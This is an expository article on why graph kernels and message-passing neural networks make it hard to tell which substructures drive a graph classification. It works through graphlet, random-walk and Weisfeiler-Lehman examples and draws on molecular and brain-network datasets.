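# Why graph kernels and graph neural networks struggle to show which substructures drive a prediction

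## What it means for a substructure to drive a prediction

Graph classification assigns a label to a whole graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and the label might record whether the compound causes genetic mutations. In a graph of a brain scan, the nodes are brain regions, an edge joins any two regions whose activity rises and falls together, and the label might be a diagnosis. Models for this task include graph kernels, which compute a similarity score between two graphs, graph2vec, which learns one vector per graph, and message-passing neural networks, which repeatedly update each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors. All of them can predict well while leaving users unsure which part of the graph mattered.

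Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) argue in *B-XAIC Dataset* that explaining a prediction helps chemists judge whether a model is reliable and may suggest new ideas for drugs. Neuroscientists need to learn which brain regions and connections best separate patients from healthy people, according to Lanciano, Bonchi and Gionis (2020) in *Explainable Classification of Brain Networks via Contrast Subgraphs*. Bahi (2026) adds in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that explanations matter to people who audit a model before its release and to fraud analysts, who must know why a system flagged an account.

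A substructure drives a prediction when the model's output for a graph depends on that part of the graph. This is a claim about the model, and testing it requires defining some terms first.

### Graphs, patterns and occurrences

These definitions follow *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020). A labelled graph consists of nodes and edges, each with a feature. In a molecule, the node feature is the chemical element and the edge feature is the type of bond. The numbering of the nodes carries no information, so two graphs count as the same, or isomorphic, if some one-to-one matching of their nodes preserves all edges and features. A graph classifier is a function from graphs to labels, fitted to examples with known labels, and it should return the same label for isomorphic graphs.

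A subgraph consists of any selection of a graph's nodes and any selection of the edges between them. An induced subgraph must include every edge of the original graph that joins two of its selected nodes. For example, deleting one edge from a triangle leaves a path of three nodes. This path is a subgraph of the triangle but not an induced subgraph, because it omits an edge between two of its nodes. A triangle therefore contains three such paths if one counts subgraphs and none if one counts induced subgraphs.

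A common example in this field is the nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms, which attaches to the rest of a molecule through the nitrogen. The nitro group as a type of small graph is a pattern, and each nitro group at a particular place in a molecule is an occurrence of that pattern. The explosive TNT has three occurrences. "The nitro group matters" can mean that the pattern tends to raise the score wherever it appears, or that one particular occurrence raised the score of one molecule. A model that works from counts records that TNT has three nitro groups but not where they are.

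The boundary of the pattern is less obvious. For *Mutagenicity*, a widely used collection of 4,337 molecules, *NICE* (2026), like many papers, takes the nitro group and the amino group (a nitrogen with two hydrogens) as the correct explanation. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) uses a larger pattern, the nitro group attached to a benzene ring. Its method edits a molecule until a trained classifier changes its prediction, and it succeeded on 115 of 116 molecules in a subset aimed at this pattern. One successful edit moved the nitro group off the ring but left the group itself intact, so for that molecule, at least, the classifier was responding to more than the nitro group's three atoms. There is also a chemical reason to consider the ring. *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) reports that a ring is not a warning sign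 on its own, but that it stabilises the structures through which nitro groups act. Scoring an explanation against the nitro group alone therefore assumes that the ring is not part of the pattern.

### Three conditions for exposing a substructure

Showing that a substructure drives a prediction requires three things. The representation must distinguish graphs that differ in that substructure, the trained model must use the difference, and some method must be able to show that it does. Any one of these can fail even when the rest of the system works correctly.

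Some representations cannot distinguish a graph made of two separate triangles from a single ring of six nodes when all nodes and edges carry the same label.

| Quantity | Two triangles | Ring of six |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 6 | 6 |
| Edges | 6 | 6 |
| Neighbours of each node | 2 | 2 |
| Three-node paths, as subgraphs | 6 | 6 |
| Three-node paths, as induced subgraphs | 0 | 6 |
| Triangles | 2 | 0 |

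A message-passing network starts every node in both graphs with the same vector. Every node has two neighbours with that vector, so all nodes receive the same update in every round, and the network's output is identical for the two graphs. If the task were to detect triangles, more training data would not help, and there would be no use of triangles for an explanation method to find. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that for any connected pattern of three or more nodes, some pair of graphs has different induced counts of the pattern, yet no message-passing network can tell the two graphs apart. *Topological Graph Neural Networks* (2021) separates the triangles from the ring by counting connected pieces and cycles, since the triangles have two of each and the ring has only one.

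This limit may matter less on real data. The theorem guarantees that some pair of graphs exists that the network cannot tell apart, but the labels on atoms in molecules often make such graphs distinguishable. Proszewska and colleagues trained a message-passing network called GIN to predict whether a molecule has more than four rings, and it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of about 99.5. This does not prove that the network counts rings, since larger molecules tend to have more rings and it could be using size instead, but it shows that a theoretical limit does not always reduce accuracy.

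A model can also ignore a pattern that it is able to detect. BA-2Motifs is an artificial dataset in which each graph contains either a planted "house" (a square with a triangular roof) or a planted five-node cycle. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a network whose internal steps convert into decision trees, so that a person can read the rule it follows. It classified every graph correctly by answering "house" if it found at least five nodes marked as belonging to a house, and "cycle" otherwise. The model never checks for the cycle, so there is no reason to expect the cycle's five nodes to explain that answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews an earlier analysis in which Faber and colleagues warn of this problem and a related one, that a network may ignore half of a pattern when the other half is enough to determine the label.

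The same mistake has occurred with real molecules. MUTAG is a collection of roughly 200 compounds, and several papers treated the nitro group as the correct explanation for its labels. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, so its presence cannot separate the classes, and that a simple rule based on how many neighbours the nodes have reaches 89% accuracy. Part of the confusion arises because some papers use the larger *Mutagenicity* collection but call it MUTAG.

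Sometimes a model bases its prediction on a property of the whole graph rather than on any substructure. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a graph having more than 12 nodes, a simple property that is hard to express by highlighting a subgraph.

In the remaining case, the model uses the pattern but the explanation method doesn't report it correctly. Proszewska and colleagues assembled 50,000 real molecules with labels that follow known rules, such as whether the molecule contains a boron atom. GIN scored an F1 of 99.8 on the boron task. When they replaced the boron atoms with carbon and kept the old labels, the score fell to 0, which is strong evidence that the network relied on the boron. They then ran more than a dozen explanation methods on GIN across their seven tasks. Methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to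 small changes in each atom's features, were good at ranking the right atoms first when the pattern was present. When it was absent, no atom should have stood out, but these methods scored between 0.39 and 0.79 on average, where 1 means that no atom ever did.

I would not blame the methods for all of this gap.

A network's output can be more sensitive to some atoms than to others even when none of them is boron, and a sensitivity score cannot show that boron is missing.

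### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation may concern one graph or the model's behaviour in general. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), on brain graphs in dementia, a local explanation takes as input one patient's graph, the model, and the model's output for that patient, while a global explanation takes the model and the entire dataset. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "instance-level" and "model-level". According to Bahi, local explanations justify a particular decision, and global ones are used to audit a model before deployment.

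Global explanations are often made by averaging local importance scores, for example to find brain regions that matter consistently across patients. But if a connection raises the predicted score for half the patients and lowers it by the same amount for the rest, its signed average is zero even though it affected every prediction.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Suppose that most of the mutagenic compounds in a training set contain a chlorine atom as well as the nitro group that makes them mutagenic. A model may learn to predict mutagenicity from the chlorine. An explanation that marks the chlorine then describes the model correctly but does not identify the cause of mutagenicity, so a chemist who removes the chlorine from a drug candidate will not make it less mutagenic.

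Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) created such a situation in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*. They generated 1,000 random graphs and attached one of two small patterns to each, and the pattern determined the class. They also added a purple node to one class and a cyan node to the other, but only in the training graphs. Four kinds of message-passing network, tested on graphs without the coloured nodes, averaged between 51% and 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, because they had mostly learned the colours. The experimenters had made the shortcut very easy to learn by giving the added colours a feature value of 100 instead of the usual 1, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

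A faithful explanation of those networks would point to the coloured nodes, so a person could see the fault. Explanation methods do not always reveal such faults. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) describes a network deliberately trained on biased data, in which the pattern that defined the class tended to appear with a particular kind of surrounding graph. PGExplainer, a method that learns which edges to highlight, still highlighted mainly the pattern, much as it did for an unbiased network. This explanation concealed the bias because it looked right to anyone who knew the intended answer.

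The same caution applies to the molecular edits described earlier. Changing the classifier's prediction for 115 of 116 molecules is good evidence about the classifier, but laboratory tests are needed to show whether the edited compounds are harmless.

### The linear classifier

One kind of model makes the link between features and output unusually plain. Let φ be a feature map, a function that turns a graph G into a list of d numbers, such as counts of d patterns. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and adds a constant b:

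f(G) = w·φ(G) + b = w₁φ₁(G) + w₂φ₂(G) + … + w_dφ_d(G) + b

The sign of f(G) decides the class. Suppose the features count nitro groups, amino groups and benzene rings, with invented weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, and b = −2. Nitrobenzene has one nitro group and one ring, so its score is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the model labels it mutagenic. The nitro group contributes 2 and the ring 0.5. These terms, wᵢφᵢ(G), explain this one prediction, while the weights w describe the whole model. The score splits this way because each feature appears only in its own product, so one more nitro group adds 2 whatever the other counts are. If the model also multiplied the nitro count by the ring count, that term would depend on both features, and dividing it between them would require a further convention.

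Lanciano and colleagues provide a real example. They compared the brain networks of 49 children with autism spectrum disorder and 52 typically developing children, and extracted two sets of brain regions. Let x be the number of edges inside the set that is more densely connected in the typically developing group, and y the number inside the set that is more densely connected in the autism group. One of their rules is that a child with y below half of x probably does not have the disorder. This is a linear classifier with f = y − x/2, so a child with x = 100 and y = 40 scores 40 − 50 = −10. A neuroscientist can interpret both terms. The features are also easier to locate than nitro counts, because each one refers to the same brain regions in every child.

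The split still has limits. In the invented molecular model, a nitro group adds 2 whether it sits on a ring or elsewhere, so the split cannot show the special role of the aromatic nitro group unless φ has a separate feature for it. Adding that feature creates a new problem if every nitro group in the training data sits on a ring. The counts of "nitro" and "nitro on a ring" are then always equal, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Their separate values depend on the fitting procedure, and a chemist cannot use them to learn whether the ring matters.

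No choice of weights can recover information that φ leaves out. If φ records only the number of nodes, the number of edges and how many neighbours each node has, the two triangles and the ring of six have the same feature vector, so every linear classifier gives them the same score. If φ also counts triangles, the vectors differ by 2 in that entry.

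## How graph kernels turn substructures into similarity scores

The linear classifier described above needs a feature vector φ(G) for every graph. A graph kernel instead takes a pair of graphs and computes a similarity score k(G, G′). This score equals the inner product of φ(G) and φ(G′), which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A function of two graphs is a kernel if it is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Positive semidefinite means that for any graphs G₁, …, G_N and any real numbers c₁, …, c_N, the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼk(Gᵢ, Gⱼ) is never negative. Some φ then exists, but computing k doesn't require writing it down, which makes kernels convenient and is also why people call them black boxes.

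### Comparing graphs part by part

Haussler (1999), in *Convolution Kernels on Discrete Structures*, proposed a recipe that most graph kernels still follow. Split each object into parts, compare the parts of one object with the parts of the other, and add up the results:

K(x, y) = Σ Σ K₁(x₁, y₁) × … × K_D(x_D, y_D)

The two sums run over every way of splitting x into parts x₁, …, x_D and every way of splitting y into parts y₁, …, y_D. An object may split in several ways, just as a word can be cut in two after any of its letters. Haussler proved that K is a valid kernel whenever the kernels on the parts are valid and each object has finitely many splits. The name R-convolution comes from the relation R that links an object to its parts.

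In the simplest case, the parts are single atoms, and two atoms have similarity 1 if they are the same element and 0 otherwise. Leaving out hydrogen, nitrobenzene has six carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens, and TNT has seven carbons, three nitrogens and six oxygens. The number of matching pairs is 6 × 7 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 57, which is the inner product of the count vectors (6, 1, 2) and (7, 3, 6). *A Unifying View of Explicit and Implicit Feature Maps for Structured Data* (Kriege, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) shows that the number of matching pairs is always an inner product of count vectors when the comparison of parts can only give 0 or 1. Such a comparison sorts the parts into classes, and φ counts the parts in each class.

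A kernel that only counts atoms ignores bonds, but it can be hard to outperform. Borgwardt, Ghisu and colleagues (2020) found in *Graph Kernels* that node label counts predicted the classes well on many standard datasets, and concluded that the graph structure in these datasets contains little information. They recommend running this kernel as a baseline. Without that comparison, a more elaborate kernel's good accuracy is weak evidence that any larger substructure mattered.

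As substructures become larger and more specific, each graph shares fewer of them with other graphs, until it resembles only itself. Kriege, Johansson and Morris (2019), in *A Survey on Graph Kernels*, call this the diagonal dominance problem, because the large values in the table of similarities lie on its diagonal. A chemist might prefer features that correspond to large, recognisable fragments, but a kernel built from them provides little basis for comparing one molecule with another.

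### Why the patterns must be chosen in advance

A kernel could compare all subgraphs instead of choosing among them, but a graph with n nodes has 2ⁿ subsets of nodes, which is more than a billion for a molecule with 30 atoms. In *On Graph Kernels*, Gärtner, Flach and Wrobel (2003) proved that computing the inner product of two graphs' counts of all subgraphs is NP-hard. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist, since it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

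They proved a related result about any kernel that gives different feature vectors to all non-isomorphic graphs. Computing it is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, a problem with no known polynomial-time solution. The proof, as Borgwardt and Yan (2008), in *Graph Mining and Graph Kernels*, present it, uses the squared distance between two feature vectors:

‖φ(G) − φ(G′)‖² = k(G, G) − 2k(G, G′) + k(G′, G′)

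For such a kernel the distance is zero exactly when the graphs are isomorphic, so three kernel values would settle the question.

Limiting the size of the subgraphs removes the obstacle, since the number of four-node subsets, for example, grows only as the fourth power of n. Practical kernels therefore restrict their patterns in advance, either by listing them or by fixing a rule that generates them, as Weisfeiler-Lehman features do. This restriction affects interpretation. A benzene ring has six carbon atoms, so a kernel that stops at five nodes has no feature for it. A model may still detect the ring through smaller fragments that tend to occur with it, but no single weight will correspond to the ring.

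### The graphlet kernel

*Efficient graphlet kernels for large graph comparison* (Shervashidze, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2009) compares graphs by counting graphlets, which are induced subgraphs with three, four or five nodes. Ignoring node labels, there are 4 graphlets with three nodes, 11 with four and 34 with five, including disconnected ones such as an edge with a separate third node. For a given graphlet size, the feature vector lists how often each graphlet occurs in the graph, and the kernel is the inner product of two such vectors. Because large graphs contain far more graphlets than small ones, Shervashidze and colleagues divide each count by the total to turn the counts into proportions.

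The two triangles and the ring of six from the previous section show how the kernel works. Each graph has six nodes, so it has 20 sets of three nodes.

| Three-node graphlet | Two triangles | Ring of six | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Path | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| One edge and a separate node | 18 | 12 | 216 |
| No edges | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The kernel value is 216. Dividing it by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives their cosine, 216 / √(328 × 184), or about 0.88. A cosine of 1 would mean that the graphs have every graphlet in the same proportions. All of the similarity comes from the one-edge graphlet. The graphs share no triangles or paths, but a reader can't tell this from either number.

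The raw value is also a poor measure of resemblance. Comparing the ring with itself gives 0 + 36 + 144 + 4 = 184, which is less than 216, so by this measure the ring is more similar to the two triangles than to itself. Dividing each graph's counts by their total doesn't help, because both graphs have 20 graphlets and every value shrinks by the same factor of 400. The cosine avoids this problem. A kernel that counted only connected graphlets would give the two graphs a similarity of 0, so they can look very similar or completely different depending on whether the designer included disconnected graphlets.

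Whether the kernel counts disconnected graphlets also affects accuracy. On MUTAG, Shervashidze and colleagues reached about 82% with all three-node graphlets but only 67% with the connected ones, which is no better than always predicting the larger class. This is probably because the molecules contain few or no triangles, so nearly every connected three-node graphlet is a path, and the graphlet proportions are almost the same for every molecule. The disconnected graphlets add information about the number of edges relative to nodes. They seem to be useful for prediction, but a chemist would not recognise an edge plus an atom elsewhere in the molecule as a substructure.

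Counting every graphlet in a large graph is slow, so Shervashidze and colleagues also estimate the proportions from random samples. For four-node graphlets, 8,497 samples keep the total error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the graph. This is enough to compare graphs overall, but it can easily miss rare patterns. Their protein graphs have 284 nodes on average, which gives about 3.8 million sets of three nodes. If such a graph contained a single triangle, sampling 4,615 sets, one of the sizes they used, would find it only about once in 800 attempts. A sampled count of zero is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is absent. Molecules do not have this problem for three- and four-node graphlets, because their atoms have few neighbours and exact counting is fast.

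### Shortest paths and random walks

The shortest-path kernel compares pairs of nodes. When labels and distances must match exactly, each feature consists of two node labels and the length of the shortest path between them, and its value is the number of node pairs that fit. The two triangles have six pairs at distance 1 and no path between the remaining pairs. The ring has six pairs at distance 1, six at distance 2 and three at distance 3, so this kernel can distinguish the two graphs. Its features are easy to name but leave out whatever lies between the endpoints. For example, "two oxygens at distance 2" fits both a nitro group, where the middle atom is nitrogen, and a carboxyl group, where it is carbon.

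Random-walk kernels count pairs of walks, one in each graph, that pass through the same sequence of labels. A walk moves from neighbour to neighbour and may revisit nodes. The widely used geometric version allows walks of any length and weights each matching pair of walks with l edges by λˡ, where λ is small enough to keep the total finite. In the two triangles and the ring, every node has two neighbours, so both graphs have 6 × 2ˡ walks of length l. The kernel value is 36 / (1 − 4λ) whether we compare the ring with the triangles or with itself, so no classifier that uses only this kernel can separate the two graphs.

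Walks are also awkward as explanations because they can go back and forth across one bond, so a long sequence of labels may describe only two atoms. Kriege and colleagues (2019) call this tottering. Long walks may also barely affect the score. Borgwardt and colleagues note that λ often has to be so small that the kernel does little more than compare edges. Shervashidze and colleagues set it to 0.0001, so each extra step reduced a walk's weight ten thousandfold. Their random-walk kernel reached 72% on MUTAG, but this is probably weak evidence about the value of longer walks.

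### From similarities back to weights

*Graph kernels for chemoinformatics* (Rupp, 2011) notes a drawback of kernel learning, which is that the solution is expressed only indirectly, as similarity to training samples. A chemist who asks why a compound looks toxic gets a list of other compounds. This drawback is the core of the claim that kernels are black boxes. The claim holds in full only if the model can't be restated in terms of features, or if those features have no understandable meaning or no separate effects. Whether any of these conditions is met depends on the kernel.

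The usual classifier is the support vector machine. Give each training graph Gᵢ a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, the machine finds the shortest weight vector w for which every training graph scores at least 1 on the correct side, and otherwise it allows some errors at a penalty. Now suppose that w had a component at right angles to all the training vectors φ(Gᵢ). Removing it would leave every training score unchanged and make w shorter, so the best w has no such component. It must be a weighted sum of the training vectors:

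w = Σ αᵢyᵢφ(Gᵢ), with every αᵢ ≥ 0

Substituting this into f(G) = w·φ(G) + b gives the form that Nikolentzos, Siglidis and Vazirgiannis (2019), in *Graph Kernels*, derive:

f(G) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(Gᵢ, G) + b

The second formula uses only kernel values, and so does the procedure that finds the αᵢ. This is the kernel trick, which lets the machine work with feature vectors without computing them. But the first formula still holds. If φ is explicit (its entries can be listed) and finite, then adding up the training vectors, weighted by their coefficients, gives w, and the model becomes an ordinary linear classifier again. Kriege and colleagues (2017) recommend this for speed, because classifying a new graph then takes one inner product instead of a comparison with many training graphs.

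For example, suppose the machine is trained on just two graphs, with the graph of two triangles labeled +1 and the ring labeled −1. Their count vectors differ by (2, −6, 6, −2), which has squared length 80. Both coefficients in the solution are 2/80 = 0.025, which gives w = (0.05, −0.15, 0.15, −0.05) and b = −1.8.

| Three-node graphlet | Weight | Contribution, two triangles | Contribution, ring |
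|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Path | −0.15 | 0 | −0.9 |
| One edge and a separate node | 0.15 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No edges | −0.05 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Score after adding b | | 1 | −1 |

The kernel form gives the same scores. For the two triangles it is 0.025 × 328 − 0.025 × 216 − 1.8 = 1, but a reader cannot tell from these numbers how much each graphlet contributes. The weights show that the model does not rely mainly on triangles, even though it separates the two training graphs perfectly. Triangles contribute only 0.1 to the positive score, while the one-edge graphlet contributes 2.7. Someone who noticed this could predict that the model would fail on a complete graph of six nodes, where every pair is joined. All 20 graphlets in that graph are triangles, but it scores 20 × 0.05 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the model places it with the ring.

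Rupp's complaint therefore applies to the usual way of writing the model, but a model that uses explicit pattern counts can be written differently. The recovered weights must still be interpreted carefully. The counts in any six-node graph add up to 20, so adding 0.1 to all four weights and subtracting 2 from b would leave every score on such graphs unchanged. Each weight is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the others. A weight also does not give the effect of editing a graph, because no edit changes only one count. For example, adding an edge to a six-node graph changes the type of exactly four sets of three nodes.

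Normalisation makes w even harder to interpret. When φ contains proportions, or when the kernel is a cosine, w still exists, but adding one occurrence of a pattern changes the total or the vector's length, which changes the other entries too. One more nitro group therefore no longer simply adds 2 to the score.

### When no readable weights exist

Computing a kernel implicitly, without building φ, does not by itself make the model unreadable. Researchers first computed the shortest-path kernel this way, although with exact matching its features are the simple list of triples given above. Kriege and colleagues (2017) also built explicit features for walks of a fixed length. They found this faster than implicit computation when walks were short and graphs had few distinct labels, but implicit computation became faster as the number of possible features grew. It is therefore worth checking whether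 an implicit kernel has a finite list of features before concluding that the model is opaque.

The geometric random-walk kernel generally has no such list, because w has an entry for each of infinitely many label sequences. Continuous node attributes cause a similar problem. Atoms may carry measured quantities such as electric charge, and two charges are rarely equal, so designers often compare them with a Gaussian function, exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²), which is close to 1 for similar values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This function has no finite feature map, only finite approximations. The standard approximations use random projections of the data, so each weight belongs to a random combination of attributes and is of little use to a chemist unless that combination has a chemical meaning.

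Applying a Gaussian to the whole graph kernel creates a different problem. The new similarity is exp(−‖φ(G) − φ(G′)‖² / 2σ²), and the Laplacian variant uses the distance instead of its square. The squared distance between the two triangles and the ring is 80, so with σ² = 40 their Gaussian similarity is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. This is the product of four factors, one per graphlet: 0.95 × 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.95. The graphlet counts are still available, but the effect of one more triangle now depends on all the other counts, so no fixed weight can describe it. The extra flexibility can still be useful. Kriege and colleagues (2019) found that simple baselines became competitive with leading graph kernels on some datasets after this change. Finding out which patterns mattered then requires another method, such as a heat map or Shapley values.

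Optimal-assignment similarities depart from Haussler's recipe of comparing every part of one graph with every part of the other. They use the one-to-one matching between the two graphs' nodes that gives the highest total similarity. This matching shows which atom corresponds to which in a single comparison, but it changes from one pair of graphs to the next. The resulting similarity is also generally not positive semidefinite. In that case, no φ of the required kind exists, so the formula for w cannot be applied. The same applies to a graph similarity based on the earth mover's distance (or Wasserstein distance), which measures how far in total one graph's node vectors must be moved to match the other's.

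One fix is to describe each graph by its distances to a few selected example graphs. A linear model trained on those distances has explicit weights, but each weight corresponds to a whole example graph rather than to a substructure.

Some assignment kernels, however, are interpretable. Kriege and colleagues (2019) report that for a restricted class of node similarities, the best matching reduces to histogram intersection, which takes the smaller of the two graphs' counts for each feature and adds them up. If one molecule has three nodes of some type and another has two, that type contributes 2. Histogram intersection is the inner product of yes-or-no features such as "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three" nodes of that type, so a support vector machine built on it has a readable weight for each threshold. A third node may therefore count for more or less than the second.

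### Locations and labels missing from graphlet counts

Because counts do not record positions, even a fully recovered weight vector w does not show where in a graph the patterns that mattered occur. To find them, someone has to search the graph again and record each occurrence. If the original counts came from samples, a complete search may give different numbers.

The search may also fail to single out any part of the graph, even when its result describes the model accurately. In the trained example, the largest contribution to the score of the two triangles was 2.7, from 18 occurrences of the one-edge graphlet. Each node belongs to nine of these occurrences, so dividing the contribution equally among the nodes involved gives every node 0.45.

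*The Graphlet Spectrum* (Kondor, Shervashidze and Borgwardt, 2009) introduced an alternative that captures the position of labelled subgraphs as well as their number. The method outperformed the leading graph kernels of the time in the paper's experiments. But it encodes this information in algebraic invariants, quantities that stay the same however the nodes are numbered, and these are harder to interpret than plain counts.

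The original graphlet kernel also ignores node labels. In a nitro group attached to a carbon atom, the nitrogen and its three neighbours form a four-node star. A carboxyl group attached to a carbon atom forms the same star when hydrogen is left out, and so does any carbon bonded to three others that are not bonded to each other. A positive weight on the star therefore cannot show that a model responds to nitro groups.

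Counting labelled graphlets solves this but creates many more features. With ten chemical elements, the star alone has 2,200 versions. Most of them never occur in real molecules, so a computer can store the vectors efficiently by keeping only the non-zero entries. It is harder to estimate the weights reliably, because MUTAG has only 188 molecules, and when there are more features than training graphs, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well.

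## What Weisfeiler-Lehman colours and message passing record

Colour refinement avoids the long list of labelled graphlets by building features only from the labelled neighbourhoods that occur in the data. One of the most widely used graph kernels counts these features, and the same procedure sets a limit on which graphs a message-passing network can tell apart.

### Colour refinement step by step

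Each node starts with a colour, which is simply its label. For an atom this is the chemical element, and in a graph without labels every node starts with the same colour. One round then recolours every node in every graph:

1. Collect the colours of the node's neighbours, including repeats.
2. Sort these colours and write the node's own colour in front of them.
3. Look up the result in a dictionary that all the graphs share. If it is not there yet, add it with a new colour.
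4. Give the node the colour from the dictionary.

As a formula, the colour of node v after round i is

cᵢ(v) = f(cᵢ₋₁(v), {{cᵢ₋₁(u) : u is a neighbour of v}})

The double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repeats do. The function f is the dictionary, which always gives different inputs different colours. If two graphs have different numbers of nodes of some colour after any round, they are not isomorphic, but matching numbers in every round do not prove that they are.

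Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels*, used the colours as features. Let nᵢ(G, c) be the number of nodes in G that have colour c after round i. Their subtree kernel with h rounds is

k(G, G′) = Σ Σ nᵢ(G, c) × nᵢ(G′, c)

where the sums run over the rounds i = 0, …, h and over all colours c. This is an inner product of two explicit count vectors, so a trained support vector machine has a weight for every colour. Computing the colours is fast, since the time grows only in proportion to the number of edges times the number of rounds. A new graph has to use the dictionary from training. If it contains a colour that no training graph had, the model has no weight for that colour, and the colour cannot affect the prediction.

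### One nitrogen atom in eight colours

Without its hydrogens, nitroethane is the chain C–C–N with two oxygen atoms attached to the nitrogen. For simplicity, the example ignores bond types. The table shows two rounds, with a number for each new colour.

| Atom | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | C | 1 = C with {C} | 5 = 1 with {2} |
| Middle carbon | C | 2 = C with {C, N} | 6 = 2 with {1, 3} |
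| Nitrogen | N | 3 = N with {C, O, O} | 7 = 3 with {2, 4, 4} |
| Each oxygen | O | 4 = O with {N} | 8 = 4 with {3} |

There are 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 distinct colours. Only C, O and 1 describe neighbourhoods without the nitrogen. The other eight include it, so a single atom contributes to eight overlapping features in the feature map.

Replacing the nitrogen with a carbon gives the skeleton of propanoic acid. Those eight colours disappear, and seven new ones appear. The two molecules share only the colours C, O and 1, so their kernel value is 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 11. The value is 23 when nitroethane is compared with itself.

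Suppose a support vector machine trains on only these two molecules, with nitroethane labelled +1 and propanoic acid −1. The method from the previous section gives w = (φ(G) − φ(G′)) / 14 and b = 1/7. In nitroethane's score, the eight colours that include the nitrogen contribute exactly 1 in total, but the plain colour N contributes only 0.07 of this. Colours 4 and 8, which belong to the oxygens, contribute 0.29 each, because the molecule has two oxygens. Ranking the colours by contribution would therefore put the oxygens first, although the nitrogen is the only atom that differs between the two molecules.

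### Trees instead of subgraphs

Colour 8 belongs to an oxygen whose only neighbour is a nitrogen, and that nitrogen's neighbours are a carbon and two oxygens. One of those two oxygens is the first oxygen itself, but colour refinement does not record this because it keeps the colours of a node's neighbours but not their identities.

A colour records an unfolding tree. This tree has a node at the top, its neighbours below it and their neighbours below them, and a node appears again whenever the walk returns to it. Schulz, Horváth and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Generalized Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernel* that the colours after i rounds correspond one to one to the unfolding trees of depth i. For example, the molecule has only five atoms, but the tree for colour 7 has eight nodes, four of which are the nitrogen.

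Colour refinement cannot separate the two triangles from the ring of six because of these repeats. All twelve nodes start with the same colour and have two neighbours each, so their colours stay identical in every round, as do their vectors in a message-passing network. The unfolding tree of depth 2 has seven nodes in both graphs. These represent five different nodes in the ring and only three in a triangle, but the trees are identical. Each round adds 6 × 6 = 36 to the kernel, so its value is 36(h + 1) whether the ring is compared with the triangles or with itself.

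*Counting Substructures with Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (Tahmasebi, Lim and Jegelka, 2020) gives the same explanation for message-passing networks, which represent a local tree of computations and lose information about which nodes are the same and how they connect. Shervashidze and colleagues also combine the colours with the shortest-path kernel, which separates these two graphs on its own, so not every kernel in the Weisfeiler-Lehman family has this weakness.

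A tree can still identify a subgraph exactly if its branches end. In colour 7, each oxygen has only one neighbour, a nitrogen, which must be the nitrogen at the top of the tree because the oxygen is attached to it. Any atom with colour 7 is therefore the centre of a nitro group attached to a carbon. But a walk around a ring can continue forever, and the tree never shows whether the walk has returned to its start.

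Colour 7 still covers only nitro groups whose neighbouring carbon has exactly one other neighbour, also a carbon. In nitrobenzene the neighbouring carbon has two other carbon neighbours, so the nitrogen gets a different colour in round 2. The nitrogen in 2-nitropropane, which has no ring, gets that same colour. Nitro groups are thus split among several colours, and after two rounds the split does not match the chemist's distinction between nitro groups on rings and on chains. Further rounds can separate these two molecules, but they also make the colours more specific, so molecules share fewer features.

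Schulz and colleagues criticise the standard kernel for treating two trees that differ in one node as no more alike than two unrelated trees. They note that most nodes have a unique tree after very few rounds. Their method groups similar trees into clusters and counts the clusters. It predicted considerably better than the standard kernel on datasets of dense and varied graphs. However, each weight then belongs to a cluster, so a reader who wants to interpret it has to check what the trees in that cluster have in common.

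### Learned vectors in place of colours

A message-passing network follows much the same routine with vectors. Each node v starts with a vector h₀(v) that encodes its label. In round t, the network combines information from the neighbours into a message and then updates the node. Chen and colleagues write the two steps as

mₜ(v) = Σ Mₜ(hₜ₋₁(v), hₜ₋₁(u), e(u, v))

hₜ(v) = Uₜ(hₜ₋₁(v), mₜ(v))

The sum runs over the neighbours u of v, and e(u, v) describes the edge between them, such as a double bond. After T rounds, a readout function R turns the multiset of all node vectors into a prediction, ŷ = R({{h_T(v)}}). Training adjusts the parameters of M, U and R. GIN, the network from the boron and ring-counting experiments, is a simple case. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*. GIN multiplies the node's own vector by 1 + ε, adds the neighbours'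 vectors, and passes the total through a small ordinary neural network.

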